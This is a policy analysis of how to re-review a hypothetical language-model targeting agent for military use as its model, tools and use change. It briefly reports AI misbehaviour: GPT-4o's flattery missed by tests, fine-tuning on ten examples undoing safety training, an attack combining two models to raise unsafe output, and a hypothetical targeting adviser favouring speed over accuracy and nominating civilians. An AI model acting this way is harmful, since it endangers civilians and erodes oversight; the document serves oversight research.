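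The general-purpose model inside the agent is harder to review by itself, because the same vendor release may draft letters in one office and rank targets in another. Under Lawand's principle, reviewers can't assess a means of warfare apart from its expected use, so they have little to examine in the model alone. They should therefore review the agent, and a vendor's new version raises a legal question when someone installs it there. If ten military agents share a model, one release can raise ten separate questions, and an agent that sorts requests for spare parts may not need a review.

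A change can also turn decision support into a weapon system, even if the model, its instructions and its test scores stay the same. Suppose the headquarters connects the approved forms to armed drones and lets the officer approve "all mobile launchers in the district" instead of individual vehicles. Directive 3000.09 treats a type of vehicle as a general class, not as a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The combined system would choose its own targets within the class, so it would probably be an autonomous weapon and need the senior review.

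### Four triggers and their errors

A trigger can miss a change that undermines the approval, or send the lawyers a change that doesn't matter. Unnecessary notices also make it easier to overlook a change that does matter, because people who have read fifty harmless notices are likely to sign the next one without much thought.

The simplest rule is to require a new legal review after any change to the reviewed configuration. If the definitions of the targeting agent's four tools each changed about 2.4 times a month, as those on the servers studied by Ameur and colleagues did, the lawyers would receive about ten changes a month. At ten days per review, three reviews would be under way at any time, not counting those for changes to the model, the instructions or the document feeds. The rule would also miss the notes that the agent writes and faults in the vendor's serving software, because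 nobody declares those.

A new review could be required when the agent's function, mission or target set changes, which happens much less often than a software update. This trigger would require a review of a decision to use the agent against people as well as vehicles, which an accuracy test on vehicles would miss. It causes few needless reviews if it applies only to uses outside the approval, since a commander could then confine the agent to part of its approved theatre without a review. However, a new vendor version normally leaves the function and target set unchanged, so the share of civilian lorries that the agent mistakes for military ones could rise from 1 to 3 per cent without any review. Directive 3000.09 partly closes this gap by including changes to algorithms, though only if the new algorithms differ substantially from those already approved.

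For language models, a measured change in behaviour is a better trigger for a new review, because it responds to an effect whatever caused it. Some of its errors are statistical. Suppose the headquarters tests 12 changes a year against three findings in the approval, using 1,800 scenarios per version, and that in 4 of these 36 comparisons an error rate has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent. With the error rates used earlier (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm), the tests would on average miss 0.8 of the 4 real changes and raise 1.6 false alarms among the other 32 comparisons. One missed change and one or two needless reviews a year might be tolerable. The larger weakness is that tests reveal only what testers thought to measure. OpenAI's checks missed GPT-4o's flattery for this reason, and tests could also miss a new permission that the agent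 never uses while being tested.

The advantage of reviewing at fixed intervals is that nobody has to notice a change first. Suppose that changes serious enough to undermine the approval occur at random, once a year on average, and that officers receive 300 forms a week.

| Time between reviews | Average wait from such a change to the next review | Forms decided during the wait | Reviews with no such change to find |
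|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 26 weeks | 7,800 | 37% |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 1,950 | 78% |
| One month | About 2 weeks | 650 | 92% |

Monthly reviews would waste most of the lawyers' time. Yearly reviews would let thousands of forms through, but they still make sense as a backstop for changes not covered by the other triggers, such as a new treaty or a habit the officers have slowly developed.

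The best rule for the targeting agent combines these triggers and ties them to the text of the approval. A change that takes the agent outside a limit in the approval goes to the lawyers. A change that could make one of the findings false goes to the testers, and then to the lawyers if the test result is inconclusive or worse than the agreed threshold. Any other change goes into the log. Someone outside the team that wants the update should sort the changes, and a yearly review should include a sample of those that were only logged.

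### The undefined word "substantial"

Several of the existing thresholds depend on whether a change is "substantial", and McKee and Colclough want the Army to define the word more strictly. In their example, from a May 2025 symposium of lawyers and technical experts, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and friendly sensors stop recognising the tanks as military objectives. Forces then need a software update, sometimes within hours. McKee and Colclough ask at what point retraining a reviewed system on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review.

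Current American rules could lead to two different conclusions. Under the Army regulation, the old opinion would probably stand, because the retrained weapon has the same intended use, attacking tanks, and the same anticipated effects. Under Directive 3000.09, the list of features includes algorithms and expected enemy countermeasures, and this update involves both, so the weapon may need two new senior approvals if it is autonomous.

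Neither rule focuses on the most important question for civilians, which is whether the retrained weapon now mistakes a lorry loaded with old tyres for a tank. Testers could check this in the hours available. If the weapon classified 300 varied pictures of such lorries without an error, its error rate on similar lorries would probably be below about 1 per cent. That wouldn't settle every legal point, but it would help the lawyer more than the word "substantial" does.

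Lawyers met the same problem earlier with cyber weapons, whose makers often have to rewrite them when the target's software changes. The *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement by independent experts of the international law on cyber operations, concludes that significant changes to a means or method require a new review. "Significant" is no clearer than "substantial", but it is easier to apply to a cyber weapon, because an engineer can list every altered line of code and usually explain what it does. Nobody can do that for two sets of model weights, so reviewers of an agent have to rely more on tests of its behaviour. This limits the comparison that *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws between cyber weapons and learning systems.

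Treating every change as suspect would also cause harm. Goussac and Liivoja point out that AI systems need changes over time to maintain or improve their safety and effectiveness, so buying them is more like buying a service than buying goods.

The EU's AI Act offers a more useful definition, though it doesn't bind the headquarters because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change, after a system's release, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new assessment.

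This definition works better because it refers to a written assessment, which anyone can consult. A military version might cover any unplanned change that affects a finding in the legal review or alters the approved use. Someone would still have to determine whether a change affects a finding, which for an agent usually means running tests. Exempting planned changes gives owners a reason to describe expected updates in advance.

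A numerical threshold would be clearer still, but it could be based on the wrong measure. In 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That may be a sensible way to divide regulatory duties between companies, but as a trigger for weapons reviews it would miss nearly all fine-tuning, including the training on ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

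### The counter-drone memorandum

The newest American wording on repeated reviews is in a memorandum on defence against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the Department of War's summary in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must also treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk.

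This rule concerns safety reviews, which deal with hazards such as accidents. For legal reviews, the memorandum generally gives lawyers ten days once they have the necessary information, and it requires components to share completed reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. If the Pentagon applied that exemption to software that nominates targets, the targeting agent might not get a full review either.

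Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, that removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to help with legal matters (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Components now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work. A footnote describes the update as removing those references, so the rule on material change and the ten-day target presumably still stand.

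The memorandum doesn't cover the targeting agent, which isn't used to shoot down drones, but the Pentagon could easily reuse its wording. The word "configuration" would help, because a new model version would be a different configuration and the ban on repeating a review would not apply. "New risk" would help less, because an update could make an existing risk worse. If an update raised the error rate on civilian lorries from 1 to 3 per cent, an official in a hurry could decide that the risk wasn't new and no review was due. "A new or greater risk" would be better wording.

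The rules on delay would also discourage officials from calling a change material. An official who refuses a counter-drone request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and the corrected memorandum has officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". A requester who gets no answer within 30 days notifies the Secretary's office. The memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of using a system alongside the risk of delay. But an official who wrongly classifies a change as immaterial causes no delay, so these rules require no explanation.

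Ten days is probably enough for the lawyers' part, because the count starts only when they have the information. Producing that information would take most of the time, since running a new version in the background of real work could take six weeks. In the meantime, the memorandum allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. It also requires officials to reuse test results from other parts of the department. For the targeting agent, another headquarters' tests of the same model would help, although they would have involved different documents and a different memory.

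### Six changes to the targeting agent

The table applies the combined rule to six invented changes. The middle column lists which of the four simple triggers would have caught each change without the others.

| Change | Simple triggers that would catch it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The no-strike list gains 40 clinics | Any change | No action beyond the log |
| The vendor's new model version replaces the old one | Any change; measured behaviour, if the tests cover the difference | New tests |
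| An update cuts the no-strike lookup's default search radius from 500 to 100 metres | Any change, if the contractor announces it; measured behaviour | New tests |
| The agent accumulates six months of notes | Measured behaviour; fixed interval | New tests |
| Each officer decides 200 forms a shift instead of 20 | Any change, if the record includes workload; fixed interval | Re-review |
| The commander wants the agent to nominate groups of armed people | Any change; function or target set | Re-review |

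Adding the 40 clinics requires no new legal review because the approval already assumes that staff will keep the list up to date. The additions make the gate stricter and don't change the software that reads the list. Staff should still check that the new entries have loaded.

When the model is new, the testers recheck every finding that depends on the model's judgement. If the results are within the reviewers' thresholds, those findings can apply again without a full review. Results that are inconclusive or outside the thresholds go to the lawyers. If the new model is much better at breaking into networks, security staff also repeat their tests of the gate.

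The reduced search radius needs an urgent fix because the lookup now misses nearby hospitals. The headquarters should stop submitting forms until the gate and the agent both explicitly request a 500-metre radius, and then repeat the lookup for some known sites. This could take an afternoon. If anyone wants to keep the radius at 100 metres, a lawyer has to decide, because the approval relied on 500 metres.

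Six months of notes need testing because they may have changed which sites the agent looks for. If the testers find a working rule in the notes, such as "buildings with guards are usually headquarters", the lawyers should see it because it affects how the agent decides what may be attacked.

The heavier workload requires a new legal review even though the software has not changed. In an eight-hour shift, an officer has 24 minutes per form when there are 20 forms, and less than two and a half minutes when there are 200. The lawyers approved a system in which a person decides every nomination, but an officer this rushed may do little more than confirm what is on the screen. Until the lawyers have reviewed the change, the headquarters should keep to 20 forms per officer and let the rest wait.

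Nominating armed people falls outside the agent's approval under almost any of the rules. Its tests covered installations and vehicles, so they don't show whether it can tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or recognise someone who is surrendering. The existing agent can continue its approved work while the lawyers consider the request.

Changes that each require only tests can still add up. Suppose the reviewers decided that a rise in the error rate on civilian lorries from 1 to 1.5 per cent would matter. Three successive model updates then each add 0.4 percentage points. If testers compare each version with the previous one, all three pass, and the error rate ends at 2.2 per cent. If they compare each version with the configuration the lawyers approved, the second update fails at 1.8 per cent.

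## Repeating the review at the pace of the updates

Suppose the vendor releases a new model every 30 days and a full legal review of the targeting agent takes 90 days. The lawyers start reviewing version 1 the day it comes out. By the time they approve it, version 4 is out, so the agent enters service three releases behind. They then review version 4, which takes another 90 days. Version 7 comes out the day version 4 replaces version 1, so the update takes the agent from six releases behind to three.

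More lawyers would help only a little. Three teams working in parallel could review every release, but each approval would still come 90 days after the release, and each model would be four releases behind by the time its successor replaced it. If the review took 10 days, a single team would approve version 1 on day 10 and version 2 on day 40. The agent would then be one release behind for ten days in every thirty and up to date the rest of the time.

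One team can repeat the review for three agents after each release. If ten agents share the model, each release creates 100 days of legal work, and the team's backlog grows by 70 days a month.

In ten days, which is also the counter-drone memorandum's limit, lawyers can read test results, question the testers and write conditions. But they can't ask for a new set of scenarios, wait to see how six months of notes change the agent, or have analysts check what stood on the nominated sites. They depend on evidence that other people designed and collected earlier. If testers need six weeks to run the new version in the background of real work, approval comes 52 days after release, including the 10-day review. If the vendor gives them the model 45 days before release, approval comes seven days after release.

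### Full and partial reviews

In a full repeat, the headquarters sends the lawyers a new record of the configuration and a complete set of test results. The lawyers ask all their questions again and sign an approval that replaces the old one. Because they look at the whole agent, they may notice a change that nobody was looking for. A full repeat makes sense for a new use, such as nominating armed people, and for the yearly review, but it can't keep up with monthly releases.

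A partial review covers only what a change could have affected. The headquarters lists the changed parts, a tester identifies the findings that depend on them, and the testers repeat the tests for those findings. The lawyers read the results and sign an addendum. The other findings stand. If a contractor rewrites the description of the map tool, for example, the testers might check which map the agent uses and whether it still consults the no-strike list.

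Deciding which findings a change affects is the difficult step, because the parts of an agent interact. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 per cent of the time alone. Separate reviews would probably have passed both models. This was a deliberate attack, not a routine update, but it is a good reason to include complete runs, from request to form, in every partial review.

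Armed forces don't yet have a proven procedure for this. The schedule in *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, puts a demonstration of incremental certification, which is similar to partial review, in 2027 to 2029.

### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. According to FDA slides, this power comes from a 2022 spending law and covers all devices, with or without AI.

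FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is not binding, gives the most detailed account of what a plan should contain. The table applies its recommendations to the targeting agent.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | For the targeting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | A short list of specific changes, with reasons, expected frequency, and whether software or people will make them | Replace the model with the same vendor's next version, at most once a month, by hand |
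| Data | How the maker collects test data and keeps it apart from training data | Scenarios that the team tuning the agent never sees |
| Retraining | What the maker retrains, how, and what sets it off | Outside the headquarters' control, because the vendor trains the model |
| Testing | Methods, statistics and pass marks, fixed in advance | The findings in the approval and their thresholds |
| Updating | How the maker installs the change, informs and trains users, and monitors the result | Fielding in stages and a briefing for officers |
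| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and ways to reduce the risks | Better reading of reports, set against new kinds of error |

The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change. It may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally.

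The current version of FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three main parts of a plan: the changes, the method and the impact assessment. It also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that coaches a user through taking an ultrasound image of the heart, with a change plan. Healthcare Dive describes a hypothetical example from the FDA of what such a plan might allow. In it, software in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the software on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing more real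 emergencies.

Under a plan like this, before the new version existed, weapons reviewers would judge whether the tests and pass marks were good enough. The headquarters would then apply them.

### Iterative assessment

Partial reviews and change plans are triggered by a change to the system. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that people can also discover a danger in a system that hasn't changed. In one of his hypothetical cases, officers under pressure send urgently worded requests to a targeting adviser built on a language model, and the model responds by putting speed before accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. The model had been capable of this from the start, but the tests had missed it.

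Kwik proposes a cycle that begins with reviewers giving a provisional approval, based on what they can reasonably know at the time. Units then report to each other and to their superiors what the system does, including any harm to civilians. Commanders who learn of a problem act on it immediately. The reviewers use the same reports to decide whether to keep, restrict or revoke the approval.

His other case shows why units need to share reports. Drones mistake civilians for targets when they see a local clothing pattern from a certain angle, and each platoon could dismiss its own incident as a freak accident. Suppose there are 12 platoons, and each normally has one such error every four months on average. A platoon would see at least one in about 22 per cent of months, so a single error is no reason for alarm. But the platoons together would expect 3 errors a month, and the probability of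 12 or more by chance is about one in 14,000.

Kwik advises commanders to act on the broadest plausible explanation until they know more. A commander might ground the drones, use them only where surveillance finds no local civilians, or keep them for defence. Flying them whenever nobody is wearing distinctive clothing would be unreasonable, because the reports don't establish that clothing is the cause. Similarly, if the targeting agent keeps mistaking clinics for barracks in one valley, the headquarters should stop nominations there before trying to reword the instructions.

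Kwik offers his framework as good practice and concedes that the wording of Article 36 hardly supports a duty to keep reviewing a weapon after adoption. He notes that Belgium's armed forces do send a weapon back for review when relevant new information appears. He expects that reviewers would need more than a month to revise a formal approval, so most of the immediate protection comes from commanders. They need to know whom their forces have harmed, but Kwik cites research that found US data on this incomplete and slow to arrive.

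### Evidence that expires

An assurance case can specify when its evidence stops being valid. The team divides the approval into narrow claims and records the evidence for each, along with what would invalidate it, such as an expiry date, a change of model or a measured shift in behaviour. When that happens, the one named person who owns the claim must either renew the evidence or stop the use that depends on it. Richard and colleagues borrow such rules from fields that include aviation, nuclear energy and finance.

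Kapusta and colleagues describe how a defence programme could build and maintain such a case. Developers first define the claims and how the people affected will accept them. They then test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case as a whole, and reassess the fielded system whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk. The framework doesn't assign these roles. Richard and colleagues don't specify how large a change in behaviour should lead to new tests, a return to the old version or withdrawal.

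### Renewing evidence after each patch

Software can do much of the renewal. After each patch, it compares the running configuration with the record, looks up which claims depend on the changed part, runs the tests for those claims, and stores the results with the exact versions. If every result is within its limit, it extends the expiry date. If not, it suspends the agent's permission to submit forms and alerts the owner. People make the decisions when they set the limits, and nobody has to look at a routine patch.

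Sofia and colleagues argue that forces need faster methods of this kind because they buy equipment over decades, while software patches arrive every few weeks or months and AI model updates can arrive within hours. Their institute has an interest in this conclusion because it offers itself as a partner for the work, but the difference in pace is real.

Renewing evidence this way takes money and attention. At Bhardwaj's $5 to $15 a run, 1,800 runs after each weekly patch would cost $470,000 to $1.4 million a year. With three tests per patch, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a sound agent would also be suspended about seven times a year. The headquarters could run 300 cases after minor patches and save the full set for new models, but it would then miss smaller changes.

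Repeated attempts can also get a bad update through the tests. Suppose engineers reword the agent's instructions ten times, and each wording is just bad enough that it should fail. If each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. A team that fails a test should therefore use new scenarios for the next attempt.

### One vendor update, handled two ways

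Suppose the vendor replaces the 2 March release of the targeting agent's model with a September release. The reviewers have already approved a change plan that allows a successor from the same vendor, on the same cloud and with the same filters, if the theatre, the target types and the officer's role stay the same. The plan includes three tests, and a new version passes each one only if the results rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rise in errors as large as the reviewers' threshold.

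| Error | Scenarios per version | Old version | New version | Largest plausible rise | Rise that matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form without an earlier no-strike lookup | 1,800 | 18 | 12 | 0.2 points | 1 point | Pass |
| Civilian lorry labelled as military | 6,100 | 61 | 67 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | Pass |
| Two reports that repeat one original | 1,200 | 36 | 54 | 2.8 points | 2 points | Fail |

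The lorry test needs more than three times as many scenarios as the lookup test because it has to detect a rise half as large. The third test fails even though the measured rise of 1.5 points is below the limit, because with 1,200 scenarios the true rise could be as high as 2.8 points. The plan therefore keeps the September release out of service.

Engineers look at the failures and find that the new model is more likely to count a reworded report as a second source. They want to add a sentence to the instructions telling the model to compare the reporting unit and time of observation across reports. The plan covers new models but doesn't mention new instructions, so the engineers send the sentence to the lawyers for a partial review, along with results from 1,200 new scenarios.

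With an assurance case, each claim stands or falls separately.

| Claim | Owner | Evidence ends when | After the September release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate blocks forms with coordinates on the no-strike list | Security officer | The gate or its list source changes, or a new model is much better at breaking into networks | Holds after new security tests |
| The agent tells military from civilian lorries | Chief tester | The model, instructions or settings change, or six months pass | Expired, then renewed |
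| Each nomination rests on two independent reports | Head of intelligence | The model, instructions or feeds change | Expired, not renewed |
| Officers can judge the forms they receive | Watch commander | Workload passes 20 forms a shift, or the kinds of error change | Expired until officers have had a briefing |

The headquarters could now ask to field the new model on the extra condition that an analyst traces both reports to their origin before a form reaches the officer. At ten minutes a form, 300 forms a week would take 50 hours. The lawyers would have to agree, because they had approved the agent to make this check and a person would now be making it. If nobody can spare the 50 hours, the agent stays on the old model.

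A change plan is simpler when every test passes, but an assurance case is more helpful when one fails, because it shows which part of the permission is missing and who has to deal with it. A headquarters could use a change plan for routine replacements and keep an assurance case for the rest.

### Fielding in stages, returning and withdrawing

After approval, the headquarters can give the new version a small share of the work at first, which limits the damage from any fault the tests missed. Suppose 2 per cent of its forms contain such an error. If it handles a tenth of the 300 weekly forms for two weeks, it produces 60 forms, and there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one contains the error. On average, 1.2 faulty forms reach an officer, compared with 12 if it had handled all the work. For an error in 1 form in 1,000, the chance of seeing one falls to 6 per cent, so a short first stage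 will probably miss rare faults.

The first stage should include difficult work, because if the headquarters tries the new version only in a quiet district with no hospitals, it will learn little about how the version handles them. Every form should also list the version that produced it, so that officers can report which version made a mistake. If ten agents share a model, the force should update them on different dates, because they could all fail for the same reason. Richard and colleagues make a similar point about relying on one or two models across a whole fleet.

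The headquarters should decide in advance what would make it go back to the old version. For the targeting agent, a single form that reaches an officer without a no-strike lookup might be enough. Any watch officer should be able to order the return, because a delay could lead to deaths, while a mistaken return would cause some inconvenience. Bringing the new version back should require approval from the people who originally accepted it.

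Returning to the earlier version doesn't undo what the faulty one has already done. If the headquarters finds a fault after two weeks of full use, the agent will have submitted 600 forms, and some approved sites may be waiting for a strike. Officers should recheck those sites first and warn every unit that received them. The headquarters also has to correct the agent's notes quickly, since Richard and colleagues warn that damage accumulates until a correction reaches every copy.

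Sometimes neither version is good enough. In the targeting adviser case, Kwik would immediately suspend the system. Even if engineers found the cause and told officers to avoid urgent words, the model might also react to anger or enthusiasm, so he would keep it out of use until testers had checked more widely for such reactions.

A headquarters can withdraw an agent only if its staff can still do the agent's work. If an analyst needs three hours to prepare a nomination by hand, 300 nominations a week take 900 hours, the work of 22 to 23 full-time analysts. A headquarters that has kept five analysts could prepare about 66 a week. So the withdrawal plan should say which nominations come first, and the staff should practise it.

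### Briefing officers who learned the old version

An officer who has worked with the targeting agent for months knows where it tends to make mistakes and checks some forms more carefully than others. A new version can make that experience misleading. Suppose the old version makes 30 false nominations in 1,000 cases, 25 of them at dusk. The officer has learned this and catches 80 per cent of the errors at dusk and 20 per cent of the rest, so nine get through. The new version makes 20 errors, but 16 of them occur in daylight. If the officer keeps checking in the same way, about 14 get through, so the more accurate model leads to more mistaken approvals.

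These figures are invented, but the human-factors research that Richard and colleagues summarise supports the mechanism. People who supervise a machine need to recognise when it is operating outside what it does well, which is harder when its behaviour shifts. A single training course isn't enough, because they need to update their understanding as the machine changes. Their trust depends on its recent successes and failures, and may not match what it can do.

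Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found that more automation usually improves routine performance but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. In studies of people supervising several machines remotely, the time they had to step in often predicted their performance better than their experience did. Most of this research is about automation in general, so applying it to a new version of a language model is an inference, though a reasonable one.

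A useful briefing would show the officer specific errors. The officer should work through perhaps 20 of the new version's forms for which the testers know the true answers, including several with the new daylight errors, and decide on each before seeing the answer. For the first two weeks, the watch commander could cut the workload from 20 forms a shift to 10, giving officers twice as long for each. The headquarters should also record which forms officers reject and why. If officers still reject many dusk forms after the dusk errors have almost disappeared, they are still checking for the old version's mistakes.

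Asking the agent to explain itself more fully isn't a reliable substitute. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, especially when they only made an answer seem more plausible. The FDA recommends that a medical device's labelling describe the version in use and omit planned changes that haven't happened, because those could confuse users. Officers, too, should have one current description of the agent instead of a growing number of update notices.

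### Objections to continuous assurance

Continuous assurance means renewing the evidence and the argument throughout service instead of settling them once before fielding. Critics could fairly say that it replaces a legal judgement with measurements. A passing result for lorries shows that an error rate is below a limit, but not that the limit is right, that the officer is exercising judgement, or that the commander is using the agent as the lawyers expected. In the September example, a lawyer might object to even a small rise in errors if all the new ones involved ambulances.

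Supporters can reply that lawyers set the limits and can keep some findings off the dashboard. For example, a person has to watch officers work to check the claim that they can judge their forms. This reply holds as long as the lawyers revisit the limits. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes that a manufacturer makes under an authorised plan, so its judgement about the plan has to last for years. Weapons reviewers should rely less on their original judgement. In the yearly full review, lawyers should examine real nominations and their outcomes before they look at any scores.

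Under continuous assurance, reviewers could also lose the power to refuse. Each update is small, staff come to depend on the agent, and a lawyer who objects to the twelfth update seems to be obstructing something already accepted eleven times. Expiry conditions help because the agent loses a permission if nobody renews the claim supporting it, so whoever wants to keep the permission has to make the case. Weapons reviewers could also approve an agent but refuse its change plan, much as the FDA can authorise a device after its maker withdraws an inadequate plan.

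But the FDA is separate from the companies it regulates and can go to court, while military lawyers usually belong to the organisation that wants the agent. Expiry conditions don't protect these lawyers from a commander who orders an extension, so any extension without new evidence should carry that commander's name and a short time limit. A headquarters will also find it very hard to refuse any update or extension if it can't do the work without the agent.

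Few states have the staff to repeat reviews this often. Kwik acknowledges that iterative review is much more demanding than ordinary review, especially for a state with limited resources. He suggests requiring manufacturers to build in monitoring. Allies could also share scenarios and test results, though each would still have to make its own legal decision. Going by the backlog arithmetic, a simpler remedy for a small force may be to use only as many agents as its lawyers can keep up with. With one team and ten-day reviews, it could use three agents updated monthly, or more if it updated them less often.

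The comparison with medical devices has another weakness. Patients don't change their symptoms to deceive a monitor, but an enemy who learned the agent's pass marks could plant reports that stay within them. Sofia and colleagues, who want to bring civilian methods into defence, accept that those methods still need testing against adversaries. It would help to keep the scenarios secret and have testers acting as attackers write new ones after every update.

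The medical approach also assumes that the manufacturer designs the change, but the targeting agent's owner receives a model that someone else has retrained for other purposes. A military plan therefore can't describe the change in advance as precisely as the FDA recommends, and has to rely more on testing the finished version. Even in medicine, a change plan alone may not be enough. The FDA suggests that devices built on generative AI may need special controls, such as a plan for monitoring performance after release.

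### What freezing costs

Freezing the agent as the lawyers approved it removes the backlog but leaves every fault in place, including those nobody has found yet. Kwik's drones and targeting adviser would have behaved just as badly if their owners had forbidden all changes. Security flaws also remain unless the owner patches them, and each patch needs at least a partial review.

A freeze on a hosted model also ends when the vendor retires that version. Anthropic gave 76 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 3.5. A headquarters that started a 90-day review of the successor on the day of the announcement would have had no approved model for 14 days. With Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days, the gap would be 30 days. A force that plans to freeze a hosted model therefore needs either a fast review ready for the day the freeze ends or a manual process to cover the gap.

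Knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose the agent misidentifies 3 per cent of vehicles of the types it saw in training and 20 per cent of vehicles of newer types. If the newer types' share of the enemy's vehicles grows from zero by one percentage point each month, it reaches 12 per cent after a year, and the overall error rate rises from 3 to about 5 per cent. New documents in the store can describe the newer vehicles, but they help only if the search finds them. Sofia and colleagues also point to Ukraine, where rapid software changes can affect battlefield results within months.

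A short freeze can still be the right choice. If the September release fails the test on independent reports, the old version is safer for the weeks engineers need to correct the instructions, because the officers already know the old version's errors. The freeze should have an owner and an end date, like any other claim in the assurance case. On that date, the owner has to show that staying on the old version is still better.
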